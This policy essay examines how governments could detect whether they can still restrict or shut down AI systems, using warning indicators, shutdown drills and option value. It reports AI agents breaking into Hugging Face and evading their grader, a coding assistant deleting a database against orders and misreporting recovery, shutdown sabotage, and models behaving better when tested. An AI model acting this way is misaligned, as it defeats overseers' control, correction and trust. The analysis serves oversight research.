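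Someone outside the company must also be able to take the measurement. *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock* (Tang, 2026) discusses OpenAI's report on the agents that broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI admitted that its models had cheated before, and Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, notes that the behaviour became public this time only because it harmed an outside company. Anyone counting publicly known incidents would have missed the earlier ones.

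Companies may game an indicator if a high reading would cost them money. They can train a model for a known test, or change the level at which they promised to act. According to an opinion piece in The Business Times, *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us*, nine of the 12 leading AI companies had set thresholds for when a model warrants caution, then moved them as competition increased.

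An indicator should also distinguish the political threshold from the technical one, because the remedies differ. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) used two language models from different laboratories to classify about 1,400 incidents of AI harm. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents that remained after screening, nobody stopped the system. That figure alone doesn't show whether people were unwilling or unable to stop it.

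Perez examined what was missing in the cases where a stop was possible but didn't happen. For economic, informational and societal harms, it was mostly legal authority or an institution to exercise that authority. For physical harms and AI agents, it was mostly the technical means of stopping the system. Legislators might still adopt a missing law, but officials can use the distinction to decide where to start.

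### Readings for the political threshold

Public opinion is the easiest political indicator to measure. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* cites an AI Policy Institute survey in which 83% of Americans wanted to regulate or slow AI development. About 65% thought US companies should pace their work even if China would not agree to a common speed.

| Political indicator | Source | Latest reading | Main weakness |
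| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Days from evidence to a binding order | Axios | About one day, for Fable 5 (June 2026) | One case, involving a three-day-old model |
| Share of adopted rules enforced | Perez | No published share; 7 of 40 AI governance instruments contain binding stopping requirements | Counts rules on paper |
| Cost of a day's suspension | Bonabi and colleagues | No daily cost; code output fell 6.4% during Italy's ChatGPT ban (2023) | Old, and rival chatbots still worked |
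| A tested substitute | MeriTalk | The Pentagon replaced Claude in just over seven months (October 2026) | The substitutes were other AI models |
| Support for limits after a warning | NDTV | 83% for regulating or slowing AI | No matching figure from before a warning |
| Whether government has its own information | Tang | OpenAI's earlier incidents surfaced only after outside harm (2026) | Officials can't count what nobody tells them |

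Most of these readings come from events that nobody designed as measurements, so each measures something slightly different from what officials need to know. Even a response time depends on which events mark its start and end. Rep. Lieu's office described OpenAI's agents as moving around the internet unchecked for four days. In Perez's account, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. By that account, the four days were the time it took to identify the source, and stopping the attack took less time.

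The second row has the biggest gap. A government could count how often officials enforce AI rules when someone breaks them, but no such count seems to exist. The rules are a poor substitute for that count, which Perez illustrates with an escalator accident. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt caught in the steps. Video shows riders passing him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them. He died ten days later. An inspector would have found nothing wrong with the arrangements for stopping the escalator, because the button was there and anyone could press it without permission.

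Polls could be much more informative if researchers asked the same people the same question before and after a serious warning. A population that could still support a limit should become more willing to accept one as the evidence gets stronger. It would be a bad sign if support hardly moved after a disaster, even if it was high to begin with. The question should also mention something people would lose under the limit, such as an assistant they use every day.

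The government's access to information affects every other indicator, since officials who learn of a danger late also start deciding late. Barnett recommends requiring developers to report capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles, with protection for whistleblowers and possibly resident inspectors like those at US nuclear plants. One test of such a system would be how many incidents officials heard about before journalists did.

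### Readings for the technical threshold

The technical indicators are mostly easier to express as numbers, but two of the most important have no published figure.

| Technical indicator | Source | Latest reading | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smallest hardware that runs the system | Barnett, for the file size | 13 H100 chips for a top open model (2026) | Developers rarely publish the size of hosted models |
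| Share of chips untracked | Epoch AI | No published share; five leading developers probably use under half of AI computing power | Hidden chips are missing from the count |
| Open-weight lag | Epoch AI and AISI | 4 to 10 months, depending on the test (2026) | Developers can train for public tests |
| Replication test results | AISI | Two models above 60% (summer 2025) | Over a year old, with simplified tasks |
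| Share of AI research done by AI | METR | No agreed share; Anthropic develops AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (October 2026) | Measures speed, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence |
| Reliance on human labour | Gruetzemacher | People still do essential work in all five kinds of infrastructure (May 2026) | Nobody has put a number on it |

The hardware figure is the hardest to manipulate for an open model, because anyone can download the model and check what hardware it needs. But the figure is already too low to serve as a warning for some restrictions, since 13 chips is within the number that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored. The open-weight lag is more useful because it still gives officials some months of notice.

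Tests of whether an AI system can replicate itself bear directly on whether it could escape a shutdown. The results are informative when researchers run the tests, but by the time researchers publish them, they may reveal little about the systems then in use.

How long a power station or data centre could operate with nobody on site would be a better measure of its reliance on human labour than the usual figures on robot deployment and production. Its owner could find out by asking the maintenance staff. IMD (2026), a Swiss business school, reports that the robotics company Figure had its fleet of humanoid robots on duty around the clock by February 2026, and that Tesla hopes to build up to 10 million robots a year by 2027. Neither shows whether robots can keep a data centre running.

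*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) predicts that a system would be much harder to shut down once it has spread to hardware such as personal computers. The share of copies running outside large data centres would therefore be a good indicator for the technical threshold, though those copies would be the hardest to count.

### A warning scale based on model behaviour

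The most developed warning scheme is in *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. It adapts a method that intelligence agencies used in the Cold War to anticipate missile launches and troop movements. Analysts choose indicators, which are developments to watch for, such as a build-up of military equipment. Evidence that one of them is happening is called an indication, and enough indications can trigger a response that officials planned in advance.

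The scheme has seven indicators, all of them kinds of behaviour by an AI model:

- scheming, or secretly pursuing its own goals while appearing to comply
- manipulating vulnerable users or its operators
- deceiving people
- resisting shutdown, correction or replacement
- acquiring resources without permission
- competently pursuing a goal that its makers did not intend
- gradually losing its safety properties after release

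The list was drawn up after four closed meetings with AI companies, researchers and policy experts between April and October 2025. Possible evidence was then sorted into levels.

| Level | What observers see |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | No indications in research or in use |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that agree |
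| 3 | Consistent patterns across different uses, or two indicators together |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, concealment and measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls compromised, corrections ineffective and harm at scale |

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no formal position on the current level. By their criteria, though, it was at least 2 when they published in February 2026, because they list an incident from real use. In 2025 an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing. It then created over 4,000 fake user records and wrongly claimed that nobody could restore the data.

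The Hugging Face break-in five months later is harder to place on the scale. About 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to be isolated from one another set up a message board, and 700 of them joined the attack, according to investigations Perez cites. They left their test environment and tried to evade the program that graded them. This seems to fit one description of level 4, in which systems can operate outside their intended limits and actively undermine safety mechanisms. But in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Verma explains that the step from level 3 to level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse the situation. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion, which suggests level 3 or lower. Two analysts could apply the scale honestly and disagree about whether people were still able to correct course.

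A bigger limitation for judging either threshold is that the scale measures what models do and largely leaves out what people can do about it. If a perfectly well-behaved system ran every hospital and bank in a country, and nobody remembered how to manage without it, the scale would put that country at level 0, even though it may have passed the political threshold. Another country could see level 4 behaviour in a model that it is able to switch off the same afternoon. Society's capacity to respond affects the rating mainly near the top of the scale, where corrections have already begun to fail.

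Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge some of the timing problem. They write that by level 4 a system may already be in use at scale and may act faster than people can respond. A government that waited until level 4 to prepare fallback procedures would probably be too late.

### Why behaviour is hard to read

Tests of model behaviour can also give false alarms. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 trials. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite this result as evidence of self-preservation. Clearer instructions to put shutdown first reduced the sabotage but didn't eliminate it in every model. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) reports that a Google DeepMind team then told three leading models exactly how to let the shutdown happen, and the resistance disappeared. The models may have been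 confused about what the researchers wanted. An official who saw only the first result would have thought the evidence of danger was much stronger than it was.

A decline in covert behaviour from one model to the next may mean that the newer model is safer, or only that it is better at spotting tests. In tests by OpenAI and Apollo Research, models behaved better when they recognised that they were being tested.

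A single warning sign is weak evidence. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) criticises earlier studies for not specifying which combination of behaviours would show that a system was approaching loss of control, and breaks the question into 13 aspects that researchers can assess together. Assessing them together should produce fewer false alarms than reacting to each alarming experiment, but the framework describes only the AI system and leaves out the society around it.

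*Signals in the Noise* (2026) proposes an international body that would search public sources for early signs of catastrophic action by AI systems and of a gradual weakening of institutions that might never produce an obvious crisis. The body would have no power to regulate companies or respond to incidents. It would also record small, contained failures that a body waiting for catastrophes would miss, such as an outage at Amazon's cloud business in which an authorised AI agent called Kiro went beyond what its operators intended.

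### One number on a clock

IMD's *AI Safety Clock* expresses the danger as minutes to midnight, the point at which uncontrolled artificial general intelligence could cause significant harm. The clock started at 29 minutes in September 2024. It stood at 20 a year later, after a four-minute jump that IMD (2025) called its largest so far, and moved to 18 in March 2026.

To set its AI Safety Clock, IMD follows more than 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds and combines the data with expert judgement. It considers how sophisticated AI systems are, how independently they operate, and how much they can do in the physical world. Regulation also affects the clock, which moved closer to midnight when California's governor vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, while the EU's AI Act helped push it back, according to IMD's *AI on the brink* (2024).

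A number like this can draw attention to a subject and record whether a particular group of experts has become more worried. It can't show which threshold is closer, because it combines technical and political changes. If new open models made a ban harder to enforce while parliament passed a strong law, the two changes could cancel out and leave the clock unchanged.

Nobody has defined how much danger a minute on IMD's clock represents, so projecting its movement forward doesn't produce a meaningful date. The clock moved 11 minutes in its first 18 months, a rate that would bring it to midnight around August 2028, but IMD itself says that it doesn't claim to predict uncontrolled AI. Outsiders can't recalculate the setting because the dashboard behind it is proprietary.

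The events that IMD says could move its clock next are more useful than the clock itself, because anyone can check whether one has happened, and dispute what it means, without having to trust a dashboard. The events it listed in March 2026 include AI agents working continuously across organisations with little human oversight, and leading models starting to coordinate with other AI systems. Four months later, OpenAI's agents coordinated an attack.

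### How much AI research is done by AI

Automated research could bring the technical threshold closer by speeding up AI development and by weakening limits on human researchers. Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of this automation, drawn from experiments, staff surveys, day-to-day operations and company accounts. Their main concern is the "oversight gap", the difference between the oversight AI research needs and the oversight it gets.

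The gap can grow without any model getting worse. In an invented example, AI agents at a company write 1,000 pieces of code a week, and 2% of them contain a serious fault. Staff can review 400 pieces and catch every fault in them, so 12 faults get through. If the agents double their output and the staff still review 400, 32 faults get through. The fault rate and the number of reviewers haven't changed, so a company that tracked only those would miss the increase.

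Five of the measures seem most relevant to the ability to restrict a system:

- **Sabotage tests.** Researchers tell an AI system to undermine experiments in a copy of the company's own set-up, and count how often the company's checks catch it.
- **Faults in AI-produced work.** The company records how many faults it finds, how serious they are, and how long they went unnoticed.
- **Subversion incidents.** The company counts real attempts by AI systems to sabotage research or hide misbehaviour.
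- **Permission lists.** The company records what AI systems may do without a person's approval.
- **Computing's share of research spending.** A rising share could mean that machines are replacing researchers.

Permission lists probably give the earliest warning, because a company has to grant a permission before a system can misuse it. They would also show whether the company ever takes permissions back. A list that only grows suggests that the company has come to depend on the access it has given.

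The other measures have clearer problems. A sabotage test shows whether the checks work but not whether a model would attempt sabotage unprompted. Incident counts miss whatever a system succeeds in hiding, so a low count could mean that the system behaves well or that it conceals its misbehaviour. Computing can take up a larger share of a company's spending simply because the company bought more chips for a large training run.

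The most revealing figures are those companies have most reason to keep private. Chan and colleagues rate the sensitivity of benchmark results and staff surveys as low, that of faults and subversion incidents as moderate to high, and that of AI use in high-stakes decisions as high. They suggest that governments collect such figures confidentially, possibly as industry-wide totals. Totals would protect trade secrets but could hide a much bigger problem at one company.

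Anthropic has already published some figures on AI's role in its development work and on its ability to oversee and intervene in what its agents do, and OpenAI has published similar ones. But according to Chan and colleagues' *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), neither company has proposed a level at which the figures would trigger limits, and the paper doesn't propose one either. A company can therefore report rising automation for years without reaching a point at which it has promised to act.

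### Shutdown drills

The most direct way to test whether people can switch off an AI system is a shutdown drill, in which an authority or company temporarily suspends the system, measures how long that takes, and records what stops working. A hospital could turn off its scheduling system for a day and count the delayed operations. A developer could measure how long it takes to block every request to one model, including requests that arrive through cloud partners.

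No government appears to have suspended a widely used AI system as a drill. The closest evidence comes from real restrictions, such as Italy's ban, the Fable 5 order and the Pentagon's removal of Claude. *The enrichment paradox* recommends regular practice without AI, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* proposes checking whether people could take back work they have delegated. Perez wants a legal duty to maintain the capacity to stop an AI agent at every site where operators could halt it, and a drill would be an obvious way to check compliance.

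RAND held its Robot Insurgency discussion exercise four times, and the Institute for Security and Technology held two discussion exercises that included elements of a loss of control. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues concluded from the institute's exercises that participants had a real gap in their knowledge of the consequences. Such exercises can expose confusion over who decides what, but they can't measure how much disruption a shutdown would cause, because no participant loses access to anything.

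Researchers have also tested how individual AI agents respond to shutdown requests. *ShutdownMod* (2026) inserts a request at a chosen point in a recording of an agent at work. The agent can stop, postpone, refuse, or ask for proof that the request comes from its authorised operator. This helps predict whether a system would comply, but a country could still be unable to manage without its agents even if they always complied.

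A short drill in working without an AI system may be a poor guide to the losses from a long suspension. If losses grow by 10% each day because backlogs build up, a 30-day suspension causes 164 times the first day's losses. If people adapt and losses fall by 10% each day, the total is only about 10 times the first day's losses. Organisations would need drills of different lengths to learn which pattern applies to them.

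A run of successful drills can also create too much confidence. A shutdown procedure that fails one time in five will still pass ten drills in a row about 11% of the time. A hostile system might let drills succeed and resist only when the shutdown is meant to last. Drills are therefore better at measuring dependence than at proving that a capable system couldn't escape.

Drills can also do harm. Stopping an escalator without cause can injure the people on it, as Perez notes, and suspending a payment system could be much worse. Organisations could start with less critical services, warn users, and keep the system ready to restart. A warning makes the drill less realistic, but the drill still shows whether anyone knows the old way of working. Drills also reduce dependence on the system, because staff get better at the old way of working by practising it.

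### Can any indicator give warning in time?

Barnett writes that "there are no reliable indicators before a point of no return". Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, how to predict what a model will be able to do before training it, or how to tell whether a system could help create a catastrophically dangerous successor. Tests often miss important abilities, so even good results are hard to translate into a level of risk.

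A crossing can still be unlikely after a fairly accurate indicator raises an alarm. Suppose a country has a 10% chance of crossing a threshold within two years, and an indicator raises an alarm 80% of the time when a crossing is coming and 20% of the time when it isn't. An alarm then raises the chance of a crossing to only about 31%. If a second, independent indicator with the same accuracy also raises an alarm, the chance rises to 64%. Real indicators often depend on the same news, though, so the second alarm would usually add less.

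The 80% and 20% are invented, and for most restrictions nobody could replace them with real figures. Researchers would need a record of past crossings to see which indicators moved first, and none exists for a country's loss of political control over AI or for a system that evades every attempt to shut it down. Stix and colleagues write that people may also struggle to recognise early warnings because they disagree about what loss of control means.

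Barnett's claim is strongest for the restriction he studies, a worldwide ban on training more powerful systems, because a secret stockpile or a single breakthrough could make the ban ineffective while every indicator looked stable.

The argument is less convincing where people can measure both quantities that matter, such as the time open-weight models take to catch up with leading closed models and the 18 months a new law might take to start. Comparing the two shows that the law would come too late, even if nobody can locate a hidden threshold. Officials can similarly compare how many days a hospital could work with paper records and how many days a suspension of the AI system would have to last.

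Indicators can also show that a margin is shrinking, even when nobody knows how large it was. If the cost of the annual drill rose steadily, that would be a good reason to invest in backups, even if no one could say when ministers would no longer be willing to order a shutdown. Barnett seems to accept this use, since he recommends that governments track both chips and AI capabilities, but he objects to waiting for a clear signal before acting.

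### Signs and proof

The clearest proof that a country has crossed the technical threshold is a restriction that fails even when the people responsible carry it out fully. Sometimes this is clear without trying a restriction, because thousands of people have already downloaded the model.

It is harder to prove that a country has crossed a political threshold than a technical one. One defeated bill is weak evidence. Repeated refusals to act on strong evidence, under different governments and after visible harm, would be far more convincing. But by then the country would have lost years, and the government could still decide to act after the next election.

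A successful restriction is better evidence, but it goes out of date. The Fable 5 order will become weaker evidence each year if organisations come to depend more on hosted models.

The record of attempts can also mislead, because officials tend not to order what they expect to fail. A government that had become too dependent to restrict any AI system might never try, and would then have no failures on record, just like a government that had faced no serious danger. To tell the two apart, officials could log every restriction they considered and dropped, with their reasons, and let an independent auditor read the log.

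## Deciding when to act if the threshold cannot be located

A government that can't tell where a threshold lies can make two mistakes. If it waits for certainty, it may not find the threshold until it has crossed it. If it acts on every alarm, it will shut down many systems needlessly, and people will start to ignore its warnings. In the earlier example of an imperfect indicator, one alarm meant a 31% chance of a crossing, so about two in three alarms would lead to needless action.

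Critics of new warnings point to earlier ones. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for a pause in giant AI experiments. In June 2026 Anthropic argued that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development. The Internet Governance Project responded that three years had passed since the first call and humans were still around.

### Groups facing a hidden threshold

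Economists have studied a similar problem in the laboratory, with climate change in mind. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, put 400 students into 40 groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each for a common pot. Every chip in the pot paid €0.05 to each member of the group, but if the pot held too few chips, every member lost €15. Before contributing, the students proposed a group target and pledged individual amounts, but they were free to break their pledges.

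Eight of the ten groups that knew they needed 150 chips avoided the loss. Ten other groups knew the threshold but not the size of the loss, which a spinning wheel would set between €10 and €20, and all ten avoided it. The remaining 20 groups knew only that the threshold was between 100 and 200 chips. None of them avoided the loss, and on average they contributed about half as many chips as the others.

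The difference comes from what one student can achieve alone. If the threshold is 150 and everyone else gives 15 chips, a student who gives nothing saves about €5 and loses €15. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip beyond the first hundred lowers the chance of the loss by only one percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.15 to the student who buys the chip, who also gets a €0.05 return, but the chip costs €1. The same chip is worth €2 to the whole group, so the group would gain from the purchase even though the student who made it would lose money.

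More generally, if the loss is X and the possible thresholds span R chips, one more chip is worth

X / R + 0.05

to the student who buys it. With a loss of €15, this exceeds the €1 price only if R is below about 15.8. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested that prediction with 50 groups.

| Chips needed | Value to a student of one more €1 chip | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who gave at least what they pledged |
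| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 if it completes the total | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Cooperation broke down about where the formula predicted. The first and last rows match the 2012 results exactly, so the two papers probably share the groups in those rows and are not fully independent.

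A warning that narrows the range might help a group that has started badly. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested this with 40 groups of six people, who contributed over ten rounds. Most groups began knowing only that the threshold was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some learned that it was between $84 and $156, which made little difference. Others learned that it was between $108 and $132, and they contributed significantly more than groups that got no warning. About 70% of the groups given this narrower range reached $120, the middle of the range, compared with 30% of groups without a warning, but with ten groups of each kind this gap could be due to chance. Only 20% of the groups given the narrower range reached the $132 that would have made them safe.

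### From climate to AI

These experiments fit a worldwide ban on training more powerful systems better than other restrictions. Each state would bear the burden of its own restraint, all states would share the benefit, and nobody knows how many untracked chips would make the ban fail. However, the students knew that every value in the range was equally likely, while nobody knows the probabilities for AI. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* reports that cooperation suffered most when players didn't know the probabilities, although *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* notes that some other studies found no significant effect.

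The comparison is much weaker for a country protecting its own ability to switch off AI systems. If a government pays hospitals to keep paper procedures, its own citizens get most of the benefit, so it has little reason to wait for other governments to pay.

The students had an easier task in some ways than governments would have, even in agreeing on a worldwide ban. They all knew that a loss was possible and would hit everyone, and the loss was at least €10 even when its size was uncertain. Governments disagree about whether AI will cause a catastrophe at all, and some expect to gain by racing. Generous students could also make up for a selfish one, but a single developer could train a catastrophically dangerous model even if everyone else held back.

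High stakes could make cooperation between states easier. If each student had stood to lose €150, one more chip would have been worth €1.55 even with a threshold anywhere from 100 to 200, so contributing would have been in each student's interest, provided the others contributed too. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, makes a similar point about two countries racing to build superintelligence. In his example, the chance of extinction is 50% if your country gets there first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival is already racing, you would rather win, but if it holds back, rushing raises the risk by 40 percentage points. He concedes that a government that dismisses the danger may rush whatever its rival does.

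Other penalties could persuade governments that don't fear the loss enough. Barrett and Dannenberg point to the Montreal Protocol, an ozone-protection treaty that restricted trade with countries that stayed out. An AI agreement might similarly deny advanced chips to nonmembers, though this would work poorly against a state that can make its own.

### The value of keeping an option

A government deciding how much to spend on preparation can use an idea from environmental economics now called option value, or quasi-option value. Arrow and Fisher (1974) introduced it in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. Fisher (1997) explains it in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* with the example of a piece of land that an owner can develop now or later, but can't restore afterwards.

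Suppose a car park on a marsh would be worth €10 million. The marsh itself is worth either nothing or €18 million, with equal probability, and a study will settle which within a year. On average the marsh is worth €9 million, so a planner who has to decide today builds the car park. A planner who waits for the study keeps the marsh if it proves valuable and builds if it doesn't, which is worth €14 million on average. Waiting is therefore worth €4 million more than building today, minus the cost of a year without the car park.

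Fisher stresses that waiting has this value only because the planner learns something in the meantime. A government that delays limits on AI without funding research or testing may gain very little. The OECD adds that the losses a policy causes can be irreversible too. For example, a ban that drove a country's researchers abroad might be hard to undo. Option value therefore favours modest sacrifices that keep open the choice between restricting AI and leaving it alone, and doesn't automatically favour doing either now.

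A simple calculation shows how high that price can be. Suppose a year's delay in preparing brings a 5% chance of losing the ability to restrict a system, and there is a 20% chance that the country will need that ability. Preparation that costs 1 unit a year is worthwhile if

0.05 × 0.20 × L > 1

where L is the loss that a working restriction would avoid. L therefore has to exceed 100 units. If a unit is €1 billion, preparation pays when the restriction would avoid more than €100 billion of damage. The government doesn't have to know where the threshold is, but it does need a rough estimate of the chance of crossing it in the coming year.

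The figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that preparation removes the whole 5% risk. If it removes only half, preparation is worthwhile only if L exceeds 200 units. The two probabilities may also be linked, because rapid progress in AI could make a country more likely both to lose the ability and to need it. If the chance of needing it were 40% in the cases where the country loses it, preparation would be worthwhile if L exceeded 50 units.

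The same reasoning gives much less support to stopping AI development immediately. If a halt caused a loss of 300 units a year, it would have to prevent a loss of more than 30,000 units to be worthwhile purely for keeping the option open. A government might still order a halt because it thought the danger was already too great, but it would need separate evidence of that danger.

### Cheap preparation

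In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that governments should avoid strict rules for now while greatly improving their ability to regulate later. They oppose a treaty banning frontier development, whereas Barnett wants to keep such a treaty possible. Both proposals require governments to know what developers are doing.

| Preparation | Proposed by | What it would help a government do |
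| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips that must prove their location in order to work | Barnett | Find hardware |
| Cloud access for small buyers instead of direct chip sales | Barnett | Keep hardware in a few large data centres |
| Export controls on chipmaking equipment | Barnett | Track new chips |
| Monitoring that can tell training from inference | Barnett | Stop new training while existing models keep running |
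| Exchanging data-centre locations with rival states | Barnett | Build trust before negotiating inspections |
| Mandatory reports and protection for whistleblowers | Both | Notice danger early |
| Government security standards for AI developers | Winter and Bullock | Prevent theft of the weights |
| A reserve of outside experts | Winter and Bullock | Respond quickly in an emergency |
| No federal override of state AI laws until federal rules exist | Winter and Bullock | Keep other lawmakers able to act |

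Reporting is probably the least burdensome of these measures. The Biden administration proposed a reporting rule that the government later abandoned. According to Winter and Bullock, it would have required about five companies to each email officials once every few months. Barnett's measures would be more burdensome. A university that now buys its own chips might have to rent computing power instead, and monitoring has to withstand attacks by a hostile state, which current prototypes cannot do.

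Winter and Bullock go too far in arguing that governments should devote almost unlimited money, effort and political capital to preparation because transformative AI could matter as much as the Industrial Revolution. A government can borrow more money, but a legislature has limited time. Winter and Bullock themselves note that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. A fight over one measure can also use up support that another needs.

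Neither list includes ways for hospitals, banks or armies to keep working without AI. A government that adopted every measure in the table could therefore know where a dangerous system was running and still be afraid to switch it off. It would also need the backup procedures and practice runs that other researchers recommend.

### Triggers agreed in advance

Winter and Bullock recommend if-then commitments, which are rules that legislators pass in advance but that take effect only if a specified danger appears. These may be easier to pass because they don't limit companies until then. If the danger appears, officials already have the authority to act and don't need a new vote in the middle of a crisis.

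An agreed trigger could also give states a known line to coordinate around, like the one the successful student groups had. But states might not fear a line that their own negotiators drew, because crossing it need not cause a disaster. They would have to attach a penalty, such as losing access to chips. Intermediate targets may help a little. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which groups that had to reach a first target by the middle of the game were modestly more likely to reach the final one.

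Triggers can go out of date quickly. Senate Bill 1047, which California's legislature passed in the summer of 2024 and the governor vetoed, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. By January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a leading model, R1, after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of R1's base model. Winter and Bullock would let a regulator update such definitions without a new law. This would be faster, but a regulator that can tighten a trigger can usually loosen it too, and voters have less influence over regulators than over legislators.

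A trigger based on what a model can do stays useful longer but may take effect too late. Barnett considers clear red lines hard to set because tests can miss important abilities. Developers also cannot fully test a model until they have trained it, and by then untraceable copies may already exist.

Officials may also refuse to act when the condition occurs, as happened with the TikTok ban. Legislators could guard against this by making permission to run a powerful model expire unless officials renew it. Delay would then stop the system. An official could still defeat the purpose by renewing every permission without review, but would at least have to sign each renewal.

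Graduated triggers reduce the disruption caused by false alarms. A first alarm could lead to extra tests of the model and a report to the regulator within days, and a second, independent alarm could lead to its suspension. The government would save its most disruptive measures for cases with better evidence, although a very fast system might act before the second alarm.

### Dangers of the power to restrict

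A government that can easily restrict dangerous AI systems can also restrict systems that merely annoy it. Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers out of their proposals because of this risk. They cite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in which they think the government abused powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies. They also acknowledge that a government might need those powers in a real emergency.

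A related objection is that regulators with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock reply that elected politicians can supervise the regulators, and that powers to collect information or hire experts are hard to abuse. I find this reply convincing for whistleblower protection but less so for Barnett's chip controls. If a chip works only after its location is verified, whoever runs the check may be able to switch off a critic's computers.

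Carlsmith's biggest concern about restraint is that it could concentrate power, mainly at the international level. Within a country, a regulator can approve or reject AI systems without building any, as the US aviation regulator certifies planes without making them. Rival states have no neutral regulator to do this. Countries might merge their AI projects into one, or a single country might use military superiority to impose limits on the rest. Checking that nobody anywhere is doing forbidden research could also require surveillance that Carlsmith finds frightening in itself.

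Unrestricted development could also concentrate power in a few companies or one government, and slowing development could give societies time to build better safeguards. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among independent bodies, requiring transparency and setting an expiry date for the powers. He is still unsure whether restraint would reduce or increase the concentration of power overall.

Carlsmith also worries that democracies could lose ground to authoritarian states if only democracies limited their developers, or if a joint slowdown gave those states time to catch up. Even an agreement that froze everyone in place would create a problem when a country wanted approval for a new model, because international inspectors might have to see its developer's secrets and could pass them to a rival. A country with a large lead can give up some of it to work on safety without falling behind,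 and measures such as reporting hardly slow anyone down. Neither point applies to a long halt, though, and Carlsmith thinks discussions of AI safety have often been too unwilling to admit that trade-off.

Badly designed restrictions could provoke a backlash without making anyone safer. The Fable 5 order, which many security experts and some European politicians opposed, came close to doing this. If chips and methods keep improving during a ban, a much more capable system could also arrive soon after it ends, in a society that has had no chance to adapt to the steps in between. Carlsmith would prefer restraint that continues from one stage of development to the next, with safety standards that developers can meet. Progress would then arrive in smaller steps than after a single long pause.

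Restrictions also delay whatever good a safe system would do. Carlsmith estimates that people face an average 0.75% chance of dying each year, and that humanity faces about a 0.1% yearly risk of an existential catastrophe not caused by AI. If safe superintelligence removed both risks, another year of restraint would have to reduce the danger from AI by 0.1 to 1 percentage point to be worthwhile. He thinks reductions of that size are quite achievable for a few years, though perhaps not for decades. Keeping a restriction in place until somebody proved an AI system completely safe could therefore do more harm than good.

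### Doubts about the danger itself

IGP rejects the premise that AI could become uncontrollable. It disputes that self-improving software will lead to an autonomous, all-powerful system, and notes that US unemployment was only 4.3% three years after the 2023 call for a pause.

Three years without a catastrophe are weak evidence against a moderate risk. Suppose somebody in 2023 thought it equally likely that AI posed no danger and that it had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe each year. After three years without one, they should still give the second possibility a probability of about 46%. Those years are much stronger evidence against a prediction that disaster would have happened by now. IGP was also writing a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which showed that AI agents could escape their test environment, though not that they could become all-powerful.

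A sceptic who put the chance of needing to restrict an AI system at 2%, instead of 20%, would still find preparation worthwhile if it protected against a loss of more than 1,000 units. Someone who put the chance at zero would not support any preparation.

IGP's doubts about enforcement are harder to answer. It argues that states would cheat on a pause, that nobody could force a large country to comply, and that an effective pause would require controlling computing worldwide. It once promoted a neutral international body to identify who was behind cyberattacks, and found that the difficulty lay in getting rival states to commit rather than in working out what to do. That experience is a good reason to doubt that better chip monitoring alone will produce an agreement. But if an accident changed governments' minds, having the monitoring already in place would let them reach a workable agreement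 much faster. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could probably prevent catastrophically dangerous systems for at least a few years by controlling computing power, even if it couldn't stop secret research.

IGP also fears that treating AI as a security threat will militarise it. In the 1970s the US government classified encryption as a weapon, then spent decades trying to keep strong encryption from civilians to protect its ability to spy. In June 2026 an executive order required agencies to use classified tests to decide which AI models the government should review before release. The reviews are voluntary, but if such tests triggered binding limits, outsiders would struggle to tell a justified order from an abusive one. Publishing the level that triggers a restriction, while keeping the test questions secret, would make such orders easier to challenge without helping companies train for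 the test.
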